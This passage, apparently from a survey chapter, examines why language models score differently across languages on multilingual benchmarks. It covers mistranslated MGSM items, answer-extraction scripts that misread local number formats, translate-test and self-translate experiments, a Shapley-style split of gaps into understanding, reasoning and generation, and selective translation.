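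The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues found that East Asian students relied on intuition more than Americans did when it conflicted with a formal rule, but found no difference in logical ability when there was no conflict. In one of their tasks, making the relevant relation more obvious was enough for Koreans to answer as Americans did. These results are much better explained by a difference in which approach people try first than by a difference in ability.

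Culture can still affect the conclusions people reach by reasoning. Briley, Morris and Simonson asked Americans and people from Hong Kong to choose among three products, one of which was a compromise between the other two. The groups chose alike unless they had to give reasons, in which case the Americans moved towards the extreme options and the Hong Kong participants towards the compromise. Both groups were reasoning, but they found different reasons convincing. If only one of the choices had been counted as correct on a test, one group would have scored lower.

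Knowledge can affect reasoning more than nationality does. When asked whether a disease in one kind of bird is likely to affect another, American undergraduates, the usual participants in psychology studies, go by how similar the birds are. Burnett and Medin report that American birdwatchers and Itza' Maya farmers in Guatemala both tend to consider whether the birds live near each other.

### Differential item functioning

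Interviews like these take hours, so makers of large school tests use statistics to find unfair questions. They look for differential item functioning, where a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. This is not the same as a difference in average scores.

Suppose 100 pupils in each of two countries take a maths test. Going by the rest of the test, 80 pupils in country A are strong and 20 are weak, while in country B 40 are strong and 60 are weak. The table gives the percentage who correctly answer each of two questions, one about bus fares and one about a baseball player's batting average.

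| Question | Strong pupils, A | Strong pupils, B | Weak pupils, A | Weak pupils, B | All pupils, A | All pupils, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus fares | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Batting average | 90 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 40 |

Pupils in country B do 20 points worse on the bus question, but only because fewer of them are strong. Pupils of equal ability do equally well, so the question shows no differential item functioning. On the baseball question, pupils in country B score 20 points lower than equally able pupils in country A. Something about that question, perhaps the sport or a bad translation, makes it harder for them. Real analyses use many levels of ability instead of two, and often estimate ability with a statistical model such as the Rasch model.

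PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, combines this check with precautions at the writing stage. Participating countries review draft questions for unfamiliar or unsuitable content. Two translators then work independently, ideally one from an English source and the other from a French source. A third person reconciles their versions, and outside verifiers check the result. Many of the money problems are set in Zedland, an imaginary country whose currency is the zed, so nobody has to convert prices and no pupil has the advantage of knowing them. mmPISA-bench, a test for language models, reuses some PISA questions.

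A field trial follows, usually a year before the main test. Specialists can use statistics to find a question that is unexpectedly hard in one country, but they need people who know the language and schools there to work out whether the cause is a mistranslation or something else local. They can then correct the question or drop it. If the problem shows up only in the main test, analysts can leave the question out of that country's results or give it a separate difficulty value there.

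The method also depends on the other questions being fair, because it uses them to measure ability. If every question on a test assumed familiarity with American life, pupils elsewhere would get lower ability estimates, and no single question would stand out. This seriously limits the method for a test like MGSM, whose problems all come from one English test.

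## Translation and scoring errors that look like reasoning gaps

MGSM, the set of translated school word problems, is the best-documented case of a test whose own faults produced a gap between languages. When Peter and colleagues at Google first ran it on 11 recent models, GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. Far more French than Swahili text is available for training, so the amount of text can't explain this order. Eight of the 11 models did worse in French than in Swahili. These models came from several companies and should handle French well, so the most likely cause is something they shared, in this case the questions and the scoring.

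### Mistranslated questions

MGSM's professional translators made small mistakes that changed the answers. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 but "every second glass" costs 60% of the price. In the German version, the discount applies to every glass after the first, so 16 glasses cost $50 instead of $64. Elsewhere in the German set, "5 less" became "5 times less", and a trader who rounds his prices to the nearest dollar in the English rounds them up in the German. A model can be marked correct on such a question only by misreading the German or guessing what the English said.

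Models sometimes guess what a mistranslated question was meant to say. In one German problem, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", which made the problem strictly unanswerable, but most models inferred the right day and solved it. Peter and colleagues found this mistake only by reading the question themselves. Counting failed questions will therefore miss some translation errors, and probably more as models improve.

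The English originals also contained errors. In one problem, Adrien's salary is 30% higher than Lylah's, but the answer key is correct only if Lylah's is 30% lower than Adrien's. If Adrien earns $40,000, Lylah earns about $30,800 on the first reading and $28,000 on the second. In another problem, about how many fish two people caught, the answer key wrongly counts starfish as fish.

A wrong answer in the key usually lowers the score in every language, so it doesn't create a gap between languages. For example, PolyMath, another multilingual maths test, had three wrong English answers that had spread to its other languages before a user of the data-sharing site Hugging Face reported them (dardem, in *Discovered Problems in PolyMath Dataset*). Ambiguous English questions are a bigger problem, because a translator may choose a meaning that the key doesn't allow for.

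A mistranslation can lead to a false diagnosis of how a model reasons. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) used a language model to sort 12 models' wrong answers by type of failure. The questions came from a multilingual version of GSM-Symbolic, a test that changes the numbers in GSM8K problems. One type of failure was noticing a necessary detail and then dropping or misusing it.

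In one round of questions, the judging model reported this failure 4.18 times as often as native speakers did, compared with 1.17 times as often in the other rounds. The Bengali and Chinese translations in that round were missing a clause that the answer depended on. The models had correctly solved the problem as translated, but the judge, which had the answer to the English version, recorded a reasoning error. Later versions of MGSM, such as *MGSM-Pro* (2026) and DAR-MGSM, have also required reviewing or correcting translations.

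### Answers that the scoring script misread

Answer extraction is the automatic step that picks the final answer out of a model's text. Peter and colleagues began with a widely used script from Kaggle, a data-science website. The script finds the word for "answer" in the language of the question, deletes any commas in the text that follows, takes the last number, and strips any zeros after a decimal point. These rules suit English, but French reverses the roles of the dot and the comma. The script therefore turns two thousand, written 2.000, into 2, and eighteen dollars, written 18,00, into 1800. If a model separates thousands with a space, as in 2 000, the script keeps only the 000.

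The replacement script takes the last number in the response, drops a final ",00" or ".00", and removes all other separators. This works because every answer in MGSM is a whole number. On a test with decimals, it would turn 3,5 into 35. Peter and colleagues warn that the script would need to be revised for other tests.

Some models answered the Bengali questions in Bengali numerals, which the Kaggle script didn't convert. Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2% in Bengali with the old script and 86.4% with the new one, on the same questions. The first score alone would have suggested that the model was poor at arithmetic in Bengali.

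The size of the error depends on how often a model follows local conventions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek, which uses separators much as French does. One of their models gave six answers with a Greek thousands separator, and the scorer rejected five correct ones. This lowered the model's score by only 0.45 points, but a fault like this penalises a model for writing numbers the way its users do, and it won't show up in English tests. The extractor for *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) applies each language's separators and converts several sets of numerals, but it misses numbers written as words.

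Sometimes the scoring script finds no answer in a response, and the tester has to decide how to count that response. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) compares three Dravidian languages with three Indo-Aryan ones. In the Dravidian languages, the scoring script found no answer in 54.3% of the responses from one small model, Aya-Vision-8B. When such responses counted as wrong, the model's accuracy dropped 13.2 points more in the Dravidian languages than in the Indo-Aryan ones. About two-thirds of that difference depended on how the scoring script treated missing answers.

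Leaving them out isn't clearly fairer, since a model that never reaches an answer may well have failed to solve the problem. Even without them, seven of the eight models still had a larger drop in the Dravidian languages, by up to 4.5 points, so the difference was probably real, though extraction faults had exaggerated it.

### GPT-5 in French

To repair the questions, Peter and colleagues picked out each translation that most of the strong models had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the English question again and checked that the new version kept all the relevant facts. The models then tried the new version. If they still failed, the team repeated the process or, if the English seemed ambiguous, reworded the question in every language. The team changed 22 of the 250 English questions and released the corrected test as MGSM-Rev2.

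They scored both sets of questions with both scripts, so the effect of each repair can be measured separately. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy in French, with its gap to English in brackets.

| | Kaggle script | Improved extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 80.0% (17.6 points) | 90.0% (7.6 points) |
| Corrected questions | 88.0% (11.6 points) | 98.4% (1.2 points) |

Better extraction alone added 10 points, or 25 questions, and corrected questions alone added 8 points, or 20 questions. Together they added 18.4 points, close to the sum of 18, so the two faults mostly affected different questions. GPT-5's English score also rose, from 97.6% to 99.6%, once the English questions were clearer. The gap to English therefore fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions.

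French scores changed the most, but scores in the other languages moved in the same direction. On the corrected test, the gap between the best and worst languages is 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of the three models scores highest in English.

### Whether the repairs closed the gap by design

Peter and colleagues repaired questions because strong models had failed them, and kept reworking them until the models succeeded, so scores near 100% are partly a product of the procedure. Suppose a French question was correct but hard to follow, and strong models failed it because their French is weaker than their English. Peter and colleagues would have replaced it with an easier version, removing evidence of a real gap as well as the false ones.

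This objection doesn't apply to the scoring. On the original French questions, better extraction alone cuts GPT-5's gap from 17.6 points to 7.6, so more than half of the gap came from right answers that the script had discarded. Only the fall from 7.6 to 1.2 depends on new questions. The German examples suggest that many of the repairs to the questions corrected plain errors. The English questions also benefited, although GPT-5 had less to gain because it already got all but six right.

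Some smaller models still do worse in other languages than in English on the corrected test. On the original test, Gemma 3 12B scored 15.2 points lower in French than in English and 13.2 points lower in Swahili, so the two languages seemed about equally hard for it. After the repairs, its French gap is only 4.0 points, but its Swahili gap is still 12.0. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scores 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili on the corrected test. GPT-5 solves 98.4% of the same Swahili questions, so nearly all of them are solvable as written.

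Some gaps therefore remained after the repairs, and these come from the models, although they may be failures of understanding rather than reasoning. The remaining gaps are weaker evidence that the repairs were fair to the strongest models, because the team chose which questions to repair by looking at what strong models got wrong.

Another complication is that models may find a model's wording easier than a person's, and Gemini wrote the new translations. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 25 models that choose between fixed options. Each model answered the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation.

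The models averaged higher scores on machine translations than on human translations in all 23 combinations of test and language, although only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On Belebele, a reading test, accuracy was 94.1% with human translations, 97.7% with machine translations and 98.8% in English. On XNLI, a test of inference between sentences, the figures were 81.2%, 87.1% and 91.2%. In both tests, using machine translations instead of human ones removed more than half of the gap with English.

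Du and colleagues suspect that the machine translations stay closer to the English, which would make them easier for these models. The machine translations might also contain fewer mistakes. Neither test involves arithmetic, and a single model did the translating, so the effect may not carry over to MGSM. If it does, some of the fall from 7.6 points to 1.2 came from easier wording. Even then, flaws in the test caused most of GPT-5's apparent weakness in French.

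MGSM also can't show whether these models would reason equally well on harder problems. Nearly every score is above 98%, which leaves little room for a difference, and Peter and colleagues acknowledge that a harder test might still reveal one.

### What translation errors cost across tests

People translated MGSM, but many multilingual tests use machine translation. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much translation errors affect scores on EU20, a collection of five English tests machine-translated into 20 European languages with DeepL.

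Nine professional linguists, one per language, each checked 25 items. They highlighted each faulty passage, recorded whether the error was one of accuracy, such as an omission, or of fluency and style, such as bad grammar, and marked it as major or minor. Four language models then did the same task so that the team could study more items than the linguists had time to check. The passages that GPT-5.2 highlighted matched the linguists' moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.55. The other three models scored between 0.13 and 0.23.

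Some errors made questions impossible to answer correctly. In one Danish question, Tim lives 3 km from school instead of 2 miles. The conversion is sensible for a Danish reader, but the answer key still assumes 2. In a French medical question, a 14-year-old boy with breast growth became a female patient, which changes the diagnosis. In a Slovenian question, two different answer options became identical.

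To measure the effect on scores, Thellmann and colleagues took 651 translated items from GSM8K and two tests of school science and exam knowledge. Eight models had answered both the translations and the English originals. The team then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the probability of a right answer:

Pr(correct in translation) = σ(β<sub>T</sub>T + β<sub>S</sub>S + β<sub>EN</sub>y<sub>EN</sub> + C)

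Here T is 1 if the translation contains at least one marked error and 0 otherwise. S does the same for faults in the English original, and y<sub>EN</sub> is 1 if the same model solved the English version. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model, each β is a weight that the regression estimates, and σ converts the total into a probability. The regression includes y<sub>EN</sub> because a question that is hard in English will probably be hard in Danish too, regardless of the translation.

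Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of 5.6 to 7.5 points, depending on which language model marked the errors. Among questions the model had solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. Faults in the English originals had a smaller and less certain effect. GPT-5.2 marked the translation as faulty for 63% of the translated answers, and the average drop in accuracy for these was 6.76 points. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points.

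That is much less than the whole gap of 14.1 points. The eight models answered 73.0% of these questions correctly in English and 58.9% in translation. Thellmann and colleagues also used the regression to predict each model's score if the translations had no errors, and the predicted scores were 1 to 4.6 points higher. Even the largest of these estimates leaves about two-thirds of the gap unexplained. The eight models are older or smaller than GPT-5, so this fits the pattern on MGSM, where some weaker models still had a gap after the repairs.

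The association in the regression may not be entirely causal, because a convoluted sentence may be harder both to translate and to understand in Danish, even for a model that can handle it in English. The average also combines harmless awkward phrases with errors that make a question unsolvable. According to the same predictions, removing the errors would barely change the ranking of the models. Translation errors therefore matter little for choosing among these eight models, but a lot for interpreting a translated score as a measure of ability.

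### School-test questions in 43 languages

PISA questions can be used to compare languages without repairing a test first, because their translations go through the double translation and outside checks described earlier. For *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) collected 25 multiple-choice questions that a model can answer from text alone, 14 on reading and 11 on mathematics, with official versions in 43 languages. They also made a second version of each with Google Translate, using French as the source for the English version.

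GPT-5.1 and two Claude models answered every version five times at each of several settings for how much they reason before answering. The table gives average accuracy across the 43 languages.

| Model and reasoning setting | Official translation | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.1, high | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, none | 87.5% | 87.5% |
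| GPT-5.1, none | 78.9% | 79.8% |

The differences between languages are small on these questions, which nobody selected or reworked in response to model failures. At the high setting and with official translations, Opus scored 100% in English, 3.4 points above its average, and GPT-5.1 scored 96.8%, 1.1 points above its average. These results support the main finding on MGSM without relying on the repair procedure used there.

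Opus scored lowest in Greek, at 88.0%, and GPT-5.1 scored lowest in Greek, Bulgarian and Spanish, at 90.4% in each. The test set has 25 questions, so always missing one in a language lowers the score by 4 points, and Opus's Greek score is equivalent to always missing three. The set is too small to show that a model is weak in a particular language. It includes Kazakh, Georgian and Basque, but not Swahili, Bengali or Telugu.

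Sapenov and Savelka suggest that good machine translation may often be adequate where no official version exists. Their results are consistent with that, at least for strong models, which can recover from an error such as "Thursday" for "Tuesday". But Du and colleagues' finding allows another explanation. Google Translate may make more errors than PISA's translators but also produce wording that is easier for models, and the two effects could cancel out.

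Machine translation doesn't always make questions easier, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos found in Greek. They used 250 GSM8K problems translated by people and 1,095 others translated by a commercial language model. They discarded translations in which the numbers had changed, a simple check that would catch "3 km" for "2 miles" but not a missing "not".

Alibaba's base model scored 95.6% on the human translations and 90.7% on the machine translations. The two sets contain different problems, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the drop. But a version that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained on Greek reasoning scored 93.6% on the human translations and 95.3% on the machine translations. They conclude that it had adapted to the Greek style of one family of commercial models, which produced both its training text and the machine translations. A tester with only the machine translations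 would have seen a 4.6-point gain from the training and wrongly attributed it to better mathematics.

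## Translating the question into English to find where a model fails

On the corrected MGSM, Gemma 3 12B still scored 12 points lower in Swahili than in English. It may have misread the Swahili problems, or it may have understood them and then reasoned badly. A simple test is to give a model the same problems in English and see which answers change.

### Translate-test and self-translate

Translate-test means translating a question into English, usually with a separate program such as Google Translate, before the model answers it. In self-translate, the model translates the question itself. For example, it first receives a Swahili question with an instruction to translate it without answering, then receives its own English version as a new question to solve.

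Self-translate, in which the model translates the question into English before answering, adds no outside knowledge. If accuracy rises, the model could already read the question and solve it, but didn't manage to do both when it answered directly. If accuracy rises only when a better translator translates the question, the problem was the model's own reading. If the model still fails with a good English version, the cause is something else, such as weak reasoning or a wrong answer key.

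*Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on MGSM with two models of the time, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Meta's Llama 2 70B. In the "no translation" column, the model received the original question and an instruction to reason in English.

| Model and language | No translation | Self-translate | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Swahili | 58.0% | 75.2% | 73.6% |
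| ChatGPT, Telugu | 26.0% | 42.8% | 67.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, German | 49.6% | 53.6% | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, Swahili | 7.6% | 8.8% | 51.6% |

ChatGPT's score in Swahili rose 17 points when it used its own English translations of the questions, and Google's translations helped no more. So it could read Swahili fairly well but made poor use of this when it answered directly. In Telugu, its own translations helped about as much, but Google's added another 24 points, so its reading of Telugu was also weak. Llama 2 gained almost nothing from its own Swahili translations but solved half the problems with Google's. It could do much of the arithmetic but couldn't read the Swahili questions.

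### The first self-translate experiments

Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) introduced self-translate in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* to test whether translate-test helps only because the translation program brings in extra knowledge. Translation programs learn from large collections of paired sentences that a language model may never have seen.

They tested four sizes of XGLM, a model family that covers many languages, and three sizes of LLaMA, which was trained mostly on English. They gave each model four example translations before it produced its own. The five tests were XCOPA, XNLI, MGSM, XStoryCloze (choosing the ending of a short story) and PAWS-X (judging whether two sentences mean the same).

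Average accuracy rose for all seven models, by between 0.3 points for the smallest XGLM and 3.5 for the largest LLaMA. The largest LLaMA went from 55.2% to 58.4% on XCOPA, from 37.0% to 43.5% on XNLI and from 15.5% to 16.3% on MGSM. Using a separate translation program raised accuracy more, but the difference shrank as the models grew. Etxaniz and colleagues concluded that language models can't use their full abilities when people prompt them in languages other than English.

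The results support that conclusion only weakly. Guessing gives 50% on XCOPA, so even the improved score is close to chance, and the gain on MGSM is about two questions per language. For some tests, Etxaniz and colleagues had to produce the non-English prompts with Google Translate, which may have disadvantaged direct answering. They also note that people had translated all five tests from English, which can distort results for methods that translate the questions back.

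In a later experiment, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026, *TAPO*) tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on MGSM. The model was only marginally more accurate when asked to translate each question into English first than when asked to reason in English straight away. Its accuracy was much higher when the team replaced its translations with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or with the original English questions.

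This experiment shows that a model which reads Swahili badly also translates it badly, so a small gain from self-translation doesn't mean that the model understood the question and failed at the reasoning.

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the model's reading. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised its Swahili accuracy from 13.2% to 40.9%. When they also rewarded translations that resembled the original English, accuracy reached 49.0%. The extra reward made little difference in Thai or Bengali, which the model already read much better.

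### Dividing the gap among three stages

Reasoning models write out a long passage of working, the reasoning trace, before they reply. When a question is in Swahili, many of them work mostly in English and then reply in Swahili. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, divide this process into three stages:

- Understanding, in which the model works out in English what the question asks.
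- Reasoning, in which it solves the problem in English.
- Generation, in which it writes the reply in the language of the question.

One example is a Korean problem about a candle that gets 2 centimetres shorter every hour and burns from one o'clock to five. The answer is 8 centimetres. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model from Alibaba, read "every hour" as "every minute", converted four hours into 240 minutes and got 480 centimetres. The multiplication was right, so the model's mistake was in understanding the question.

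Kang and colleagues made two changes to measure how much each stage contributes to the gap. To remove failures of understanding, they wrote the opening of the model's reasoning trace themselves, stating that the model understands the question as follows and then giving the test's English version. The model still sees the Swahili question and continues the trace from this opening. To remove failures of generation, they took the answer from the trace instead of the reply.

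This gives four accuracies for each language. S<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy with no help, S<sub>U</sub> with the English supplied, S<sub>T</sub> with the answer taken from the trace, and S<sub>UT</sub> with both changes. S<sub>best</sub> is the unaided accuracy in the model's best language, which is usually English. The gap is S<sub>best</sub> − S<sub>0</sub>, and they divide it like this:

understanding = ½[(S<sub>U</sub> − S<sub>0</sub>) + (S<sub>UT</sub> − S<sub>T</sub>)]

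generation = ½[(S<sub>T</sub> − S<sub>0</sub>) + (S<sub>UT</sub> − S<sub>U</sub>)]

reasoning = (S<sub>best</sub> − S<sub>0</sub>) − understanding − generation

If understanding or generation comes out negative, they set it to zero.

The first two lines are a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for dividing a joint effect among its causes. They contain averages because the effect of one change can depend on whether the other has already been made. For Qwen3-1.7B in Swahili, supplying the English translation adds 60.5 points if the answer comes from the reply and 71.2 points if it comes from the trace. The formula averages the two.

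Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger model, solved 29.3% of the easy problems from PolyMath in Swahili. It solved 88.0% with the English supplied, 31.7% with the answer taken from the trace, and 90.1% with both. Its best language was English, at 96.5%, so the gap was 67.2 points:

- Understanding: ½[(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = ½[58.7 + 58.4] = 58.55 points.
- Generation: ½[(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] = ½[2.4 + 2.1] = 2.25 points.
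- Reasoning: 67.2 − 58.55 − 2.25 = 6.4 points.

Understanding therefore accounts for 87% of the gap. The same calculation works for the other models whose accuracies Kang and colleagues report. The table gives the results for Swahili on the easy problems, rounded to one decimal place.

| Model | No help | English supplied | Gap to English | Understanding | Generation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
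| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.2% | 67.7% | 82.9 | 65.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3% | 88.0% | 67.2 | 58.6 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 93.3% | 35.0 | 32.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 92.0% | 21.9 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.7% | 88.8% | 17.3 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 6.9 |

Larger Qwen models have smaller gaps mainly because they understand more of the Swahili. GPT-OSS 20B, the strongest of the five models in Swahili, has a much smaller gap, and failures of understanding account for only a little over half of it.

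Harder problems didn't expose a large separate weakness in reasoning. On difficult competition problems, Qwen3-4B scored 53.9% in English and 28.8% in Swahili, and supplying the English version raised the Swahili score to 50.4%. Kang and colleagues also found that the better a model translated a language into English, the closer its accuracy in that language came to its accuracy in its best language, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten languages and five models. The correlation alone is weak evidence, since a model is likely to both translate and score poorly in a language with little training text, but it is consistent with the results of supplying the English version.

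The reasoning share needs more caution because it was not measured by changing the reasoning, but is whatever remains of the gap after the other two changes. This can mislead, as in German, where Qwen3-4B scored 88.0% on the easy problems, 8.5 points below English. The formula assigns less than 2 of those points to understanding, none to generation and the rest to reasoning. Yet the model had the English question in its trace and was working in English, so it is hard to see why its reasoning would have been worse.

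Faults in the test could explain some of this leftover. PolyMath's easy problems overlap with those of MGSM, and Peter and colleagues found several mistranslations in MGSM's German version. When the German question differs in meaning from the supplied English, the model may follow the German and get the problem wrong. The formula then counts the error as a failure of reasoning.

### What else the supplied English changes

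When a test has been translated from English, the English version that Kang and colleagues give the model is the original question, so it does more than help the model understand the Swahili.

Replacing a translated question with the original English can undo a translation error. In a case like the German problem that had lost its "not", the English restores the word, and a model that had correctly solved the German problem as written now gives the expected answer. Under Kang and colleagues' definition, this is an understanding failure, even though the model understood the question it was given.

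GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model may also do better on the original English because some of the problems were in its training data word for word.

Another experiment by Kang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much these two effects matter. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translate the Swahili questions into English and supplied those translations in place of the original English versions. A fresh translation will usually keep an error that is already in the Swahili and won't reproduce the original wording exactly. Qwen3-4B's score on the Swahili questions still rose from 29.3% to 85.3%, which is nearly all of the gain it made with the originals, when it reached 88.0%.

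The Telugu result is less clear. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 80.5% with GPT-4.1's translations and to 87.7% with the original English questions, so about 40% of the gain depended on having the originals. Translation errors in the Telugu questions, familiar wording in the originals, or mistakes by GPT-4.1 could explain the difference. These comparisons don't set a strict limit either, because GPT-4.1 may have been trained on the GSM8K problems and may restore some of the original wording.

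The supplied English also keeps the American setting, so the method can't detect when a failure has a cultural cause. If a model can recall some fact about American life only when it reads English, it will answer correctly with the supplied English, and the formula will count the original error as a failure of understanding.

The formula would also count a cultural assumption that changes the answer as a failure of understanding. For example, a Swahili question about where people keep their savings might have an answer key that contains the American answer. A model might give a sensible Kenyan answer to the Swahili question, then switch to the American one when given the question in English. The formula would treat the Kenyan answer as a misunderstanding.

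The method therefore covers only the top row of the four-cell grid. This is probably a minor problem for arithmetic, where the answer rarely depends on custom. It would matter more for a commonsense reasoning test such as XCOPA. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mathematics and science.

### Mistranslation during English reasoning

Researchers can also look for misunderstanding by reading the wrong answers. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, gave GPT-5.5 each question a model had got wrong and the model's reply, and asked whether the reply showed a serious misreading. The 1,250 easy problems covered ten languages, including Yoruba and Zulu.

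Qwen3-4B gave 433 wrong answers, and GPT-5.5 found a serious misreading in 358 of them (83%). The much larger GPT-OSS 120B gave 142 wrong answers, and 59 of them (42%) showed such a misreading. The two models made about the same number of other errors, 75 and 83. On these problems, nearly all of the larger model's advantage came from misreading fewer questions.

A reasoning trace can clearly show a misreading that the user can't see in the reply. In one Swahili problem, a family has adopted 7 kittens, one of its cats has had three times that number, and another has had 12, for a total of 40. GPT-OSS 20B wrote in its trace that parts of the Swahili were ambiguous. It then tripled 12 instead of 7 and confidently replied that there were 55 kittens.

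These models usually translate the question themselves as they begin to reason, so reasoning in English can introduce errors. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) studied this with QwQ-32B, another open model from Alibaba. They instructed it to reason in English, collected its wrong answers, and asked GPT-4o mini whether each reasoning trace had omitted or mistranslated part of the question.

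On MGSM, the judge found such an error in 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions, the gap was smaller, at 44% and 33%. Native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam checked 150 of the judgements on MGSM and agreed with 77% of them.

Saji and colleagues say the model would have avoided these errors by reasoning in the language of the question. The judge didn't test that, because it looked only for omissions and mistranslations in the English trace. A model that misreads a Telugu sentence when reasoning in English may well misread it when reasoning in Telugu. Saji and colleagues also found that reasoning in English was generally more accurate, with a larger advantage in low-resource languages.

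In one example, the model reasoned correctly in Hindi but not in English. Mike has three pen pals, writes each of them two five-page letters a week, and takes six minutes per page, which comes to three hours a week. In English, the model treated the two letters as his weekly total and answered two hours. In Hindi, it counted six letters and answered three hours.

Even this example is ambiguous. The Hindi word for "each" stands next to "week", so the sentence can also mean that they send two letters every week. The Hindi test is a machine translation that people checked, so the English reasoning may have followed the Hindi as written, and the Hindi reasoning may have reached the intended meaning by chance.

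A model can also misread a question and still answer it correctly. Huang and colleagues found an example after training their small model on Swahili problems with a reward for right answers only. The problem says that a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and asks for the total. The model misread this as a problem about bird cages, but it added two and half of two and correctly answered three. A score on a translated test can therefore overstate how well a model understands the language. Supplying the question in English won't reveal such cases, because the answer was already right.

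### When translation makes answers worse

Translating a question into English doesn't always help a model when the question was originally written in another language. If models simply worked best in English, translation should help on every kind of question. Liu and colleagues used M3Exam, a collection of real school exam questions from several countries, and chose the language and social science questions because these were likely to need local knowledge. One question is about a Swahili proverb.

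Translation into English helped Llama 2 70B in every language, but it lowered the Chinese scores of Qwen1.5-72B and Yi-34B, two models from China that are strong in Chinese. But on the Chinese version of MGSM, Yi-34B scored 71.2% with Google's translations and 65.2% when it reasoned in Chinese. Translation therefore raised Yi-34B's Chinese score on a test originally written in English and lowered it on one originally written in Chinese.

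Culture is one possible reason, but language papers also contain questions about the language itself. A question about the wording of a Chinese sentence may no longer make sense in English, even if answering it requires no knowledge of Chinese customs.

Liu and colleagues also collected requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, and used GPT-4o to score models' responses with and without translation. ChatGPT did better with the original requests in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, while Llama 2 did better with translation in every language. The pattern was similar for the requests that GPT-4o classified as requiring cultural knowledge. This suggests that translation hurt ChatGPT mainly because it already handled those languages well, whatever the subject.

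A newer test gave a result similar to that of the exam questions. In *CulturALL* (2026), which sets tasks in the cultural context of each language, accuracy was 36.4% with English translations of the prompts, about 8 points lower than with the originals. *CulturALL*'s explanation is that translation loses some of the cultural context. Models may also recall local knowledge more easily in the local language, a possibility that *The Masked Advantage* (2026) investigates. A drop in accuracy after translation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

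### Translating only when the model needs it

Since translation can help or harm, and takes time and money, Kang and colleagues tried translating only the questions that a model had misunderstood, a method they call selective translation. The model first works on the untranslated question. A small classifier then uses the model's internal activity at the end of the trace to predict whether the model misunderstood the question. If the classifier predicts a misunderstanding, GPT-4.1 translates the question and the model starts again with the English translation in its trace.

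The classifier was trained on problems that the model solved only when given the English version, and on problems it solved without help. On the easy PolyMath problems, selective translation raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy across ten languages from 81.1% to 88.0% while translating 19% of the questions. Translating all of them gave 89.4%. Most of the benefit was in Swahili, where the classifier sent 86% of the questions for translation and accuracy rose from 29.3% to 81.3%.

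GPT-OSS 20B had much less to gain. Its average rose from 88.0% to 88.9% with selective translation and was almost unchanged, at 87.9%, when the team translated everything. Full translation raised its scores in Swahili and Telugu but lowered them in Thai and Bengali by about 3 points each. When a model already handles a language well, translation errors can lower its scores more than translation raises them.

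Running the model twice is slow, so Kang and Kim trained Qwen3-4B to trigger a translation itself. For each training question, they compared four attempts without an English translation and four with one, and labelled translation as useful if the success rate was at least 50 percentage points higher with it. During training, a right answer without translation received a reward of 1. A right answer with translation received 1.1 if translation was labelled useful for that question and 0.9 if it wasn't. A wrong answer received 0.

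Training with a translator raised average accuracy across ten languages and four sets of maths and science questions from 44.9% to 54.4%, with 20% of the questions translated. Translating every question for the untrained model gave 55.4%. Training with a reward for right answers but no translator raised accuracy only to 46.0%, so most of the improvement came from translation. The trained model used slightly less compute than the original, partly because it wrote shorter traces.

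The model was trained this way only on Arabic, Thai and Swahili questions, but it also learnt to request English translations of questions in other languages. On the easy problems, its accuracy rose from 8.5% to 56.3% in Yoruba and from 8.0% to 87.2% in Zulu. Its requests were selective. In Yoruba, it requested a translation for 61% of the questions that the original model could consistently solve only with English, and for 23% of those the original model could consistently solve without it.

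The Yoruba and Zulu gains may be larger than users of those languages would see. GPT-4.1 translated the easy problems from English into both languages and then back again. It may translate its own Zulu more accurately than Zulu written by a speaker of the language.

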